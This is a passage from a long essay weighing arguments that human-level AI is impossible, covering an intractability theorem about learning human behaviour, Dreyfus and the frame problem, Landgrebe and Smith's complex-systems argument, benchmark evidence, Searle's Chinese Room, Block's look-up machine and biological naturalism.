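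The gap is in the second step of the reduction, which runs Ingenia's method on samples from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. These samples have nothing to do with people, so a method that worked well on human behaviour might fail on them completely. It then could not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The formal AI-by-Learning problem allows such samples because it accepts any distribution, although its informal description is about human behaviour.

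This is the usual limitation of worst-case analysis. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but many of the cases may still be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, for example, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip design. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more carefully than the paper's headline claim does. It describes learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but anyone who tries to build a mind will make such assumptions.

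If the proof worked, it would also rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs that people sorted into categories, and researchers use 1,000 of these categories to test image recognition. In the proof's terms, each photograph is a situation and its category is the human behaviour. A suitable algorithm exists, since people can do the task, and random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Every condition the proof relies on holds, so learning to classify these photographs even slightly better than chance should be intractable. But in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had the right category among its top five guesses about 85% of the time.

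Van Rooij and colleagues allow that a problem like this may be solvable for trivially simple situations, where $n$ is small, but $n$ is large here. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for these networks, takes about 1.2 million bits, far more than most typed conversations. If the difficulty grew like $2^n$, the number of steps would have over 360,000 digits.

Defenders of the proof could also reply that ImageNet is a narrow task, while human abilities apply to an unlimited range of subjects. In a footnote to a 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may predict people's performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". But the proof doesn't rely on the breadth of human abilities. It uses only strings of digits, and its central task has just two possible behaviours, which is about as narrow as a task can be. If the proof fails for narrow tasks, its defenders need another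 reason to think it would succeed for broad ones. The article restates the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

Language is one of the broad abilities the theorem is supposed to cover, and here its conclusion is false. Suppose the situation is the beginning of an English sentence and the behaviour is the next word the writer chose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess is right 0.002% of the time, while a program that always guesses "the" is right about 5% of the time. This program can therefore meet the theorem's low standard for English text, although Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing AI systems fail to meet it.

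### Three obstacles to a repair

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour in particular is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to this.

A proof about human-like behaviour needs a precise definition of that behaviour. Mathematicians can prove things about a distribution only if they can describe it, and nobody has a mathematical description of what people do. A complete description would already be a large part of a theory of the mind, and engineers might be able to use it.

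The argument must also account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Given that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, almost everyone expects 4 to go with 8, though infinitely many formulas fit the three examples and give a different answer. Neural networks have biases too, such as a tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. A learner may need little data if its biases suit human behaviour, and an impossible amount if they don't, so a proof would have to show that no feasible learner has suitable biases.

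Repairing the theorem is harder than it sounds. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like algorithm exists. If it does, then so does a "learner" with a perfect bias, which ignores all data and immediately prints that algorithm. Telling an engineer to write this program would be useless advice, but because the program exists, the repaired theorem would have to be about which learning methods engineers can find, not just which ones exist. More realistically, children learn to talk from a limited number of sentences, presumably because evolution gave them helpful biases, and engineers can try to build in such biases too.

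The last obstacle is that anyone trying to save the proof by considering only part of human behaviour would have to define that part precisely and show that it matters. People can do some things that are extremely hard to predict. For example, someone with a secret key could encrypt messages by hand, and no known method could learn to predict the results from examples. But an AI could fail to predict these messages and still easily beat chance on human behaviour as a whole. It would also be no less capable than a person, who couldn't predict them without the key either.

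### The size limit

Another weakness of the proof is its limit on the program's length. In the perfect case of Hirahara's problem, a very simple rule determines $y$ from $x$. The rule picks out certain places in the string $x$, and $y$ is 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. If the rule picks the first, third and fourth places, then $y$ is 1 for the string 10110, because all three places contain a 1.

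Hirahara points out that a rule that fits the samples can easily be found with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. For strings of 1,000 digits, writing down the rule takes about 1,000 digits, each recording whether the corresponding position in the string counts. Deciding whether a much shorter program could also fit the samples is NP-hard.

If $K$ left room for the longer program, Ingenia would have no trouble with these cases. Real engineers rarely need the shortest possible program, and they often train networks with far more weights than they have examples. Hirahara's result allows for programs longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows slowly with $n$. But whether learning is still NP-hard with no limit on size is an open question, and Hirahara describes fundamental obstacles to proving that it is. Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar (2026),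 in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, proved hardness with a much wider gap in size, but they relied on further unproven conjectures from cryptography and logic.

This weakness is easier to repair than the one Guerzhoy found. If secure encryption is possible, some rules that are quick to compute are intractable to learn even without a size limit, much as Turing's example suggests. A new proof could start from one of those rules. But encryption schemes are designed to be unpredictable, and most human behaviour is not, because people usually want others to understand them.

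### Worst cases and inevitability

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite extreme from van Rooij and colleagues, arguing that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI or people can do. It describes the theory's results as mainly about deterministic, fully general solutions. This is too dismissive. The Ingenia Theorem also covers methods that use random choices. Banks rely on encryption, which assumes that some problems are intractable in typical cases and not just the worst ones, and training an AI on human behaviour would be hopeless if that behaviour were like encrypted text.

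If P ≠ NP, the theorem does support the claim that no learning method can succeed on everything. When machine learning works, it is because the method happens to suit the data. Nobody has proved that any current method suits the whole range of human cognitive work, so progress could stall on abilities whose patterns these methods are bad at finding. This is a fair objection to the claim that more data and bigger networks are mathematically certain to produce human-level AI.

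Van Rooij and colleagues go further, arguing that calling AGI inevitable means claiming to have a tractable procedure that is certain to find it, and that their theorem shows no such procedure can exist. But the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every distribution, and an engineer only needs one that works for the distribution in our world. People can also have good reasons to expect success without a proof. For example, nobody had proved that AlexNet would work before its designers trained it.

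Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that can talk. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. Because of the selection effect discussed earlier, extraordinary luck is harder to dismiss than he suggests. A less drastic explanation, which is compatible with P ≠ NP, is that the problem evolution solved was not one of the worst cases.

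### Routes that do not imitate behaviour

Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would still apply only to machines that learn to act like people from samples of human behaviour. Ingenia may use any method, but has no information about people other than those samples.

In whole brain emulation, researchers would measure the brain's cells and connections directly instead of inferring them from the person's behavior. If they can measure the parts separately, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses rather than exponentially. Measuring living brains may still prove too difficult, but that would be for the practical reasons already described.

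An earlier set of theorems, by Patricia Rich and colleagues including van Rooij, comes closer to this route. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) explains that they concern a scientist called Dr Conjectura, who knows something about a system's behaviour and inner workings and wants to infer the process that explains them. The problem is uncomputable if the explanation can be of any length and NP-hard if its length is limited, even when the system itself runs efficiently. These are worst-case results too. A team that copied a brain part by part could succeed without solving this problem, because it would not need to infer a compact explanation of how the brain thinks.

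A rerun of evolution would select programs for how well they solved problems in their environment, not for how well they imitated people. Engineers already use a version of this idea that needs far less computation, in which a program tries things and receives a reward when they work. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Someone might well be able to prove a worst-case theorem about learning from rewards, but AlphaZero shows that such a theorem would imply little about a particular game.

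AlphaZero also shows why the theorem's target is the wrong one for human-level AI. In AI-by-Learning, a program is right only when it does what a person might do, so any brilliant move that no human player would think of would count as an error. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" minds as if one proof could cover both, but a human-level machine has to do people's work at least as well as they do, and it may do so in ways that no sample of human behaviour contains. Companies first train today's language models to predict human text, then often reward them for correct proofs and working code. Even a repaired theorem would apply directly only to the first stage.

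## The argument that human skill cannot be modelled

An older argument against human-level AI is that people do not seem to follow rules when they ride a bicycle or calm an upset friend, and if skill contains no rules, a programmer has none to write down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued along these lines from the 1960s until his death in 2017. Jobst Landgrebe, who has built AI systems commercially, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a more mathematical version. They argue that nobody can adequately model a person or the world people have to deal with.

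### What Dreyfus was attacking

Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that computer programs lacked three abilities that people use all the time: being dimly aware of things they are not attending to, telling what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He concluded that tasks requiring these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He was therefore criticising a method of building AI, and he left room for machines that worked differently.

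*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a late-1980s essay by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, traces the history of this method, now known as symbolic AI. Its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that minds and computers are both intelligent because they manipulate symbols by formal rules. Programmers therefore wrote down facts about the world as symbols, along with rules for deriving further facts. The early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, and in 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

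Around 1970, researchers at MIT tried the method on "microworlds", small artificial domains with few facts. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for instance, obeyed typed commands about a set of toy blocks. The researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and join them together. The Dreyfus brothers thought this could not work, because real domains such as business or the theatre are not self-contained and make sense only to someone who already has everyday common sense.

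### The frame problem

Suppose a programmer builds a household robot in this style. Its database records that the cup is on the table, the wall is white and the radio is on. It also has a rule that moving the cup to the sink changes the cup's location. The robot cannot deduce from these that the wall is still white after the move, so the programmer has to add a statement that moving the cup does not change the wall's colour, and another that it does not turn off the radio.

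The frame problem, in its original, technical form, is the difficulty of telling a program what each action doesn't change without writing a separate statement for every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that with M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N such statements. A robot with 100 actions in a house with 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. The usual remedy is the common sense law of inertia, a default assumption that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does.

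The robot can't tell from the default where to look for that evidence. If the cup was holding down some papers next to an open window, moving it matters a great deal. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, uses "frame problem" in this wider sense, for the difficulty of explaining how any non-magical system is sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

*Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (University of Houston, 1998), a set of class notes on Dreyfus, illustrates this with a bet on a horse race. Goldenrod beside the track is normally irrelevant to who will win, but it matters if a jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but the program would then need a second rule for when the allergy rule is relevant, a third for when the second is relevant, and so on without end.

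Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, proposed organising facts into "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a child's birthday party, with the usual details already filled in. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that the program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the birthday frame. If it needs another frame to do that, it must first recognise that the other frame applies, and so on indefinitely.

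Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how people escape the regress. He thought common sense is mostly know-how. A child who plays with water and sand every day for years learns how they typically behave and what to do about it, without acquiring a theory of liquids and solids. Similarly, experienced carpenters see a situation as calling for a certain action because of their bodies, past practice and goals, without consulting a list of facts about hammers. The Dreyfus brothers suspected that nobody could find a theory of everyday physics because none exists.

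Some AI researchers took this argument seriously. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal description of their surroundings, which could go out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by reacting to things according to their role, such as a block of ice close enough to kick. Dreyfus welcomed both but thought they had avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because the designers had decided beforehand what could be relevant and neither system could learn that anything else was.

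### What is left of it now that machines learn

Neural networks learn, and the Dreyfus brothers wrote early on that the networks' success might show that people behave intelligently without any theory of the world. But they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A number sequence in an intelligence test has many possible continuations, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is reasonable. If designers build their own sense of what is reasonable into a network, it will fail in contexts they did not think of. If they don't, the network may need a brain's size and structure to acquire the sense that people share, and perhaps also human needs, emotions and a body that can be hurt.

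Dreyfus was largely right about written rules. Symbolic AI never produced common sense, and the systems that now handle everyday questions learned from examples instead, so his objection does not apply to them. If you tell a current chatbot that the favourite's jockey is allergic to goldenrod and the track is covered in it, the chatbot will identify the problem, although nobody wrote it a rule about plants. The regress arose because rules about which facts matter need further rules for when to apply them. A network does follow rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but it applies the same arithmetic to every input and so needs no further rule.

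Dreyfus's requirement that a machine have a human body and human needs is also much less convincing now that language models have picked up a good deal of our sense of relevance from text alone. His argument now applies mainly to human-like AI. A machine could generalise differently from people and still do their work well, but not too differently if the work is for people. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported trouble with working out what users want is the kind of failure he expected. Physical skill is also still harder for machines than many kinds of abstract reasoning, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

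Ragnar Fjelland (2020), a philosopher of science, revived the argument and applied it to big data and deep learning. He holds that general AI is impossible in principle because, in Dreyfus's phrase, computers are not in the world. On this view, a machine that only processes data can't properly handle questions about cause and effect, which people learn about by acting on things and seeing what happens.

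This is a sensible criticism of a program that only finds correlations in a fixed set of data, but it is much harder to see why it should hold in principle. An AI agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and reads the error message acts on something and sees what happens, though only in a narrow domain. A robot can do the same by picking up cups. Fjelland could answer that being in the world also means growing up in a society and caring how things turn out. Perhaps it does, but then he needs to name some work that a machine could never do without these things.

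### From conversation to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that a machine must be able to hold a conversation to count as AGI, and that no machine will ever be able to. They gave three reasons why a machine cannot be trained to converse convincingly. First, dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model. Second, it varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data. Third, much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a record of their words leaves it out.

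This prediction has done badly. Within six years, GPT-4.5 passed for human in most short typed conversations. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they meant dialogue "in its full generality", which is much harder than a few minutes of chat. But the three obstacles are supposed to apply to any open-ended conversation, and language models trained on ordinary text overcame them well enough to fool most of the judges.

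Their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, makes a broader argument:

1. A computer can only run mathematical models.
2. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore no computer can match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system whose parts depend on each other, and which exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and evolves, so that even the set of states it could be in can change. Smith claims in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that overcoming the barrier to modelling such systems would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. According to the university, he and Landgrebe also think that engineers could never build a machine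 to rival a crow.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. In a bottle of water that nobody disturbs, each molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle in the long run. You could therefore learn the same thing by following one molecule for long enough as by taking a snapshot of all of them. A process $X(t)$ is ergodic in this sense if its average over time, along a single history, equals its average $E[X]$ over all possible histories:

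$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05,$$

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose the other half. A win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out per round as

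$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%.

Both can be true after only two rounds. If four players each start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences, one ends with $225, two with $90 and one with $36. Their average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the typical player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead, but a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000.

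### Why past data might not help

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on the examples it has seen,

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. Engineers use this as an estimate of the error the model will make in use. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the new cases never do. However well a model did in training, it then has no guarantee of doing well tomorrow.

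That last step is correct, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. In the gamble, the distribution of players' wealth after 1,000 rounds looks nothing like the distribution after ten, so a program that only memorised typical amounts of money would fail. But a program that calculated the two multipliers from a few hundred tosses could describe the game at any later stage, because the rule never changes.

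Landgrebe and Smith accept that their example is easier to model than real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that claim, which ergodicity does not establish. Human life has some recurrent patterns. For example, people queue, haggle and comfort each other in ways that a visitor from another century could mostly follow. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models capture most of syntax. How much of the rest is regular enough to learn is an empirical question.

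### Their answer to brain simulation

One objection is that a brain is a physical system, so by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They are materialists, and they do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the equations and the starting state. They argue that no one could ever obtain these, because a full description would have to cover every particle in the brain and the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information.

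They are surely right about the particles. But the goal of brain emulation is a much coarser description, roughly at the level of cells, and they don't address that level separately in their argument.

Proponents of this argument add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment. This is true, but it doesn't show that human skill cannot be modelled, because a surgeon has the same limits. A copy that coped with surprises as well as the surgeon does would be good enough.

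The admission that a brain's behaviour would be computable given the right description implies that some program could cope with a changing world as people do. The argument is therefore about the difficulty of finding that program. Van Rooij and colleagues reached the same position by a different route with the Ingenia Theorem.

### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, accuses Landgrebe and Smith of confusing two meanings of "cannot". He points out that they keep writing of "known" and "existing" mathematics and then conclude that no machine will ever succeed. Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility without such a proof. To rule out future mathematics, they cite the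 opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton might have said the same about the mathematics they lacked.

Rapaport also denies that a model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads. He thinks they have to, because an agent that tried to take everything into account would never act.

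In his view, Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they claim that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its errors grow exponentially. Weather models do have this problem, and a forecast of the rain in one town a month from now is almost worthless. But the storms they simulate still form and move much as real ones do. Similarly, exponential errors would prevent a machine from predicting what a particular person will say next month, but not from saying something sensible itself.

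Rapaport's reply counters the claim that human skill cannot be modelled, but it gives little reason to expect success. A usable model of human intelligence could still take centuries to build, and he doubts that neural networks alone will be enough.

### People also learn from the past

People, like machines, face a changing world with no guarantee that what they have learned will still apply. Everything a person brings to a new situation comes from past evolution and that person's life so far. Yet people cope with new jobs, new countries and new technologies. A physical system must therefore be able to learn things from a limited past that are useful in an unfamiliar future.

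Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But a newborn baby can't drive in an unfamiliar city, and an adult who can has had decades of preparation. If they mean that no specific preparation is needed, then general preparation must explain the ability, and they have not shown that only brains can have it. They can't appeal to anything non-physical, because they don't believe anything non-physical exists.

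People keep learning, however, while a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so its knowledge gradually goes out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The argument about changing distributions is strongest against such models, but nobody has shown that this weakness of current systems is permanent. Engineers can retrain a model or let it look things up, and they may find a way for it to learn continuously.

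The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book adds an argument in line with Dreyfus's views. They argue that suitable training data could never exist because much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious. But a robot can produce its own data by trying to fold a shirt, even though nobody has written down how to do it in enough detail. Rapaport also takes up Turing's suggestion that people might have to raise an AI from childhood in human society.

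### Are benchmark scores evidence of general ability?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the tests many people would cite against them are unreliable. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which top models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training.

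Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent this, when it was released in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith fairly note that its problems are also longer and harder. They see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In another example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result.

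The memorised solutions are a good reason to distrust high scores on old public tests. But some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith say that bad tests do not prove machines incapable. However, they predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests that models have not seen and companies cannot optimise for, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material.

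The claim that machines cannot handle anything new is false if taken literally, because chatbots already respond to new sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty words, so almost any long sentence you type to a chatbot is new to it. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail at new kinds of problem, and ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of that. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

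The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the model received on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the working record of what has happened so far.

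The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. But Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about machines, and a model with better memory software is still a machine, so the 99.9% score is also evidence against it, unless OpenAI designed that software for games like these. Companies also had six months to practise on the public sample games, so the unseen ones were not wholly unfamiliar. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, either score is very hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't handle what they haven't seen. Landgrebe and Smith's paper came out five weeks later and does not discuss the result.

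FrontierMath gives similar evidence from mathematics. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. The correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so it tests OpenAI's models less independently than ARC-AGI-3 does.

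Landgrebe and Smith could accept all these scores and fairly reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules, whereas a job or a friendship does not. The rules a player works out in an ARC-AGI-3 game hold until it ends, but a manager's market may change from one year to the next. The nearest evidence comes from real work, where OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, success rates on such work should level off well below those of people, whatever engineers try. The agents' success rates at least doubled between March and October 2026.

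## The argument that computation is not enough for a mind

Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail at some of the things people do. The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is instead that a computer could answer questions as well as any person and still understand nothing, because running a program is never enough to produce a mind.

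Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also wanted to refute functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, whatever material they occur in.

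### The Chinese Room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will say no, though the story never states this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

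Searle imagines carrying out by hand a computer program that answers questions about stories in Chinese, a language he cannot read. He sits in a locked room while people outside pass him a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese writing that he sees only as squiggles. He follows an English rulebook to work out which shapes to send back. The rules are so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. Yet he has no idea what the story is about. He is doing everything a computer would do when it runs the program, so if running it does not make him understand Chinese, it cannot make the computer understand Chinese either.

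Searle also presented the argument as a derivation from axioms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* covers. In outline:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meanings. People's thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
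4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Few people deny that minds have meanings, and the claim that programs are formal is close to Turing's definition of computation. People mostly disagree about whether form alone can produce meaning, and Searle offers the Chinese room as evidence that it can't.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common response is that Searle is only one part of the system. The rulebook, the paper and the store of symbols are parts too, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

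Searle's critics can say that he would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He finds this absurd. The English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if taking in and putting out information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since we could also describe digestion as information processing.

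Searle's stomach example is a fair warning against seeing minds everywhere, but a stomach cannot answer questions about a story. His memorising argument assumes that if he does not understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him can, and defenders of the systems reply reject that assumption. The room is also a poor guide to what a large system might do. A neural network with a trillion weights needs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one piece of a word. At one step per second, Searle would take more than 60,000 years. Intuitions about what such a process would understand are hard to trust, though Searle could fairly reply that speed alone does not create meaning.

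Another response is to give the computer a body. A robot with a camera and arms could connect its symbol for a hamburger to actual hamburgers, which might give the symbol a meaning. Searle replies that anyone who argues this way concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. But the response was about the robot, so his answer works only if the ignorance of one part shows that the whole understands nothing. It therefore depends on his answer to the systems reply.

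### Block's machine

Searle's rulebook could be arbitrarily sophisticated, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine with almost no sophistication, much like Maudlin's table. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the judge answers, the machine repeats this process with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

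The machine would pass any hour-long Turing test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess to anyone who doesn't know that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

Like Maudlin, Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how behaviour is produced. He would count Martians with a psychology very different from ours as intelligent, and he rules out only some methods, such as looking up stored replies. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that such a machine's use of language, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might point to its ignorance of recent news. But Block notes that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe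 who has heard no news for 25 years, and such a person could still be intelligent.

The machine would be as impossible to build as the table. Block takes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of conversations is

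$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

Storing just one reply to each possible remark would save a lot of space, but the number of replies would still grow by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> with each remark the judge typed. Five remarks would require 10<sup>75</sup> stored replies and six would require 10<sup>90</sup>. Even if each reply took up only one atom, the observable universe would not contain enough atoms to store the replies to the sixth remark.

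Block, too, answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his claim is about a concept. But the arithmetic means that a real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses cannot be looking up whole replies, so it must have a far more compact way of working them out. Such behaviour is therefore good evidence that the machine is doing more than look-up, but it doesn't show that the process is human-like or that the machine has experiences.

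### Biological naturalism

Searle also considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man who runs the program by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. Block similarly doubts that a computer calculating the path of every particle in your body would be thinking. If they are right, a whole brain emulation could do a person's job without having a mind.

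Searle allows that people could build a thinking machine. He holds that brains are thinking machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers would think too. He writes that whether some other chemistry could have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. In his view, which became known as biological naturalism, conscious states are higher-level features of the brain that arise from its biology, but he leaves open which parts of that biology matter.

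The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) tries to fill that gap in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not require these systems to be carbon-based, so an artificial system that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious. A critical essay, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, calls his article "probably the most developed case" for this approach.

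He argues in part that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to keep damaging chemicals from building up, so their signals are hard to separate from their metabolism.

The rest of the case starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the wrong guesses. Some of these guesses are about the body and help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and much of the experience of being a self come from this regulation. Even single cells constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, and computers do not, so he suspects that experience depends on life, down to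 the level of cells.

This is a plausible account of why human experience is so full of bodily feelings, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing without a metabolism could experience anything. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth himself presents his arguments as reasons to doubt that AI could be conscious, not as a disproof.

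He also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather, so simulating a conscious brain might not produce consciousness. A comment on the forum post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, because simulating something reproduces it only if that thing is a computation. Neither example settles whether consciousness is a computation.

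### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that the material makes no difference. He defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, in fine enough detail, have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of how its parts affect one another, whatever they consist of. His argument runs roughly as follows:

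1. Suppose a silicon copy of you had the same functional organisation as your brain but no experiences.
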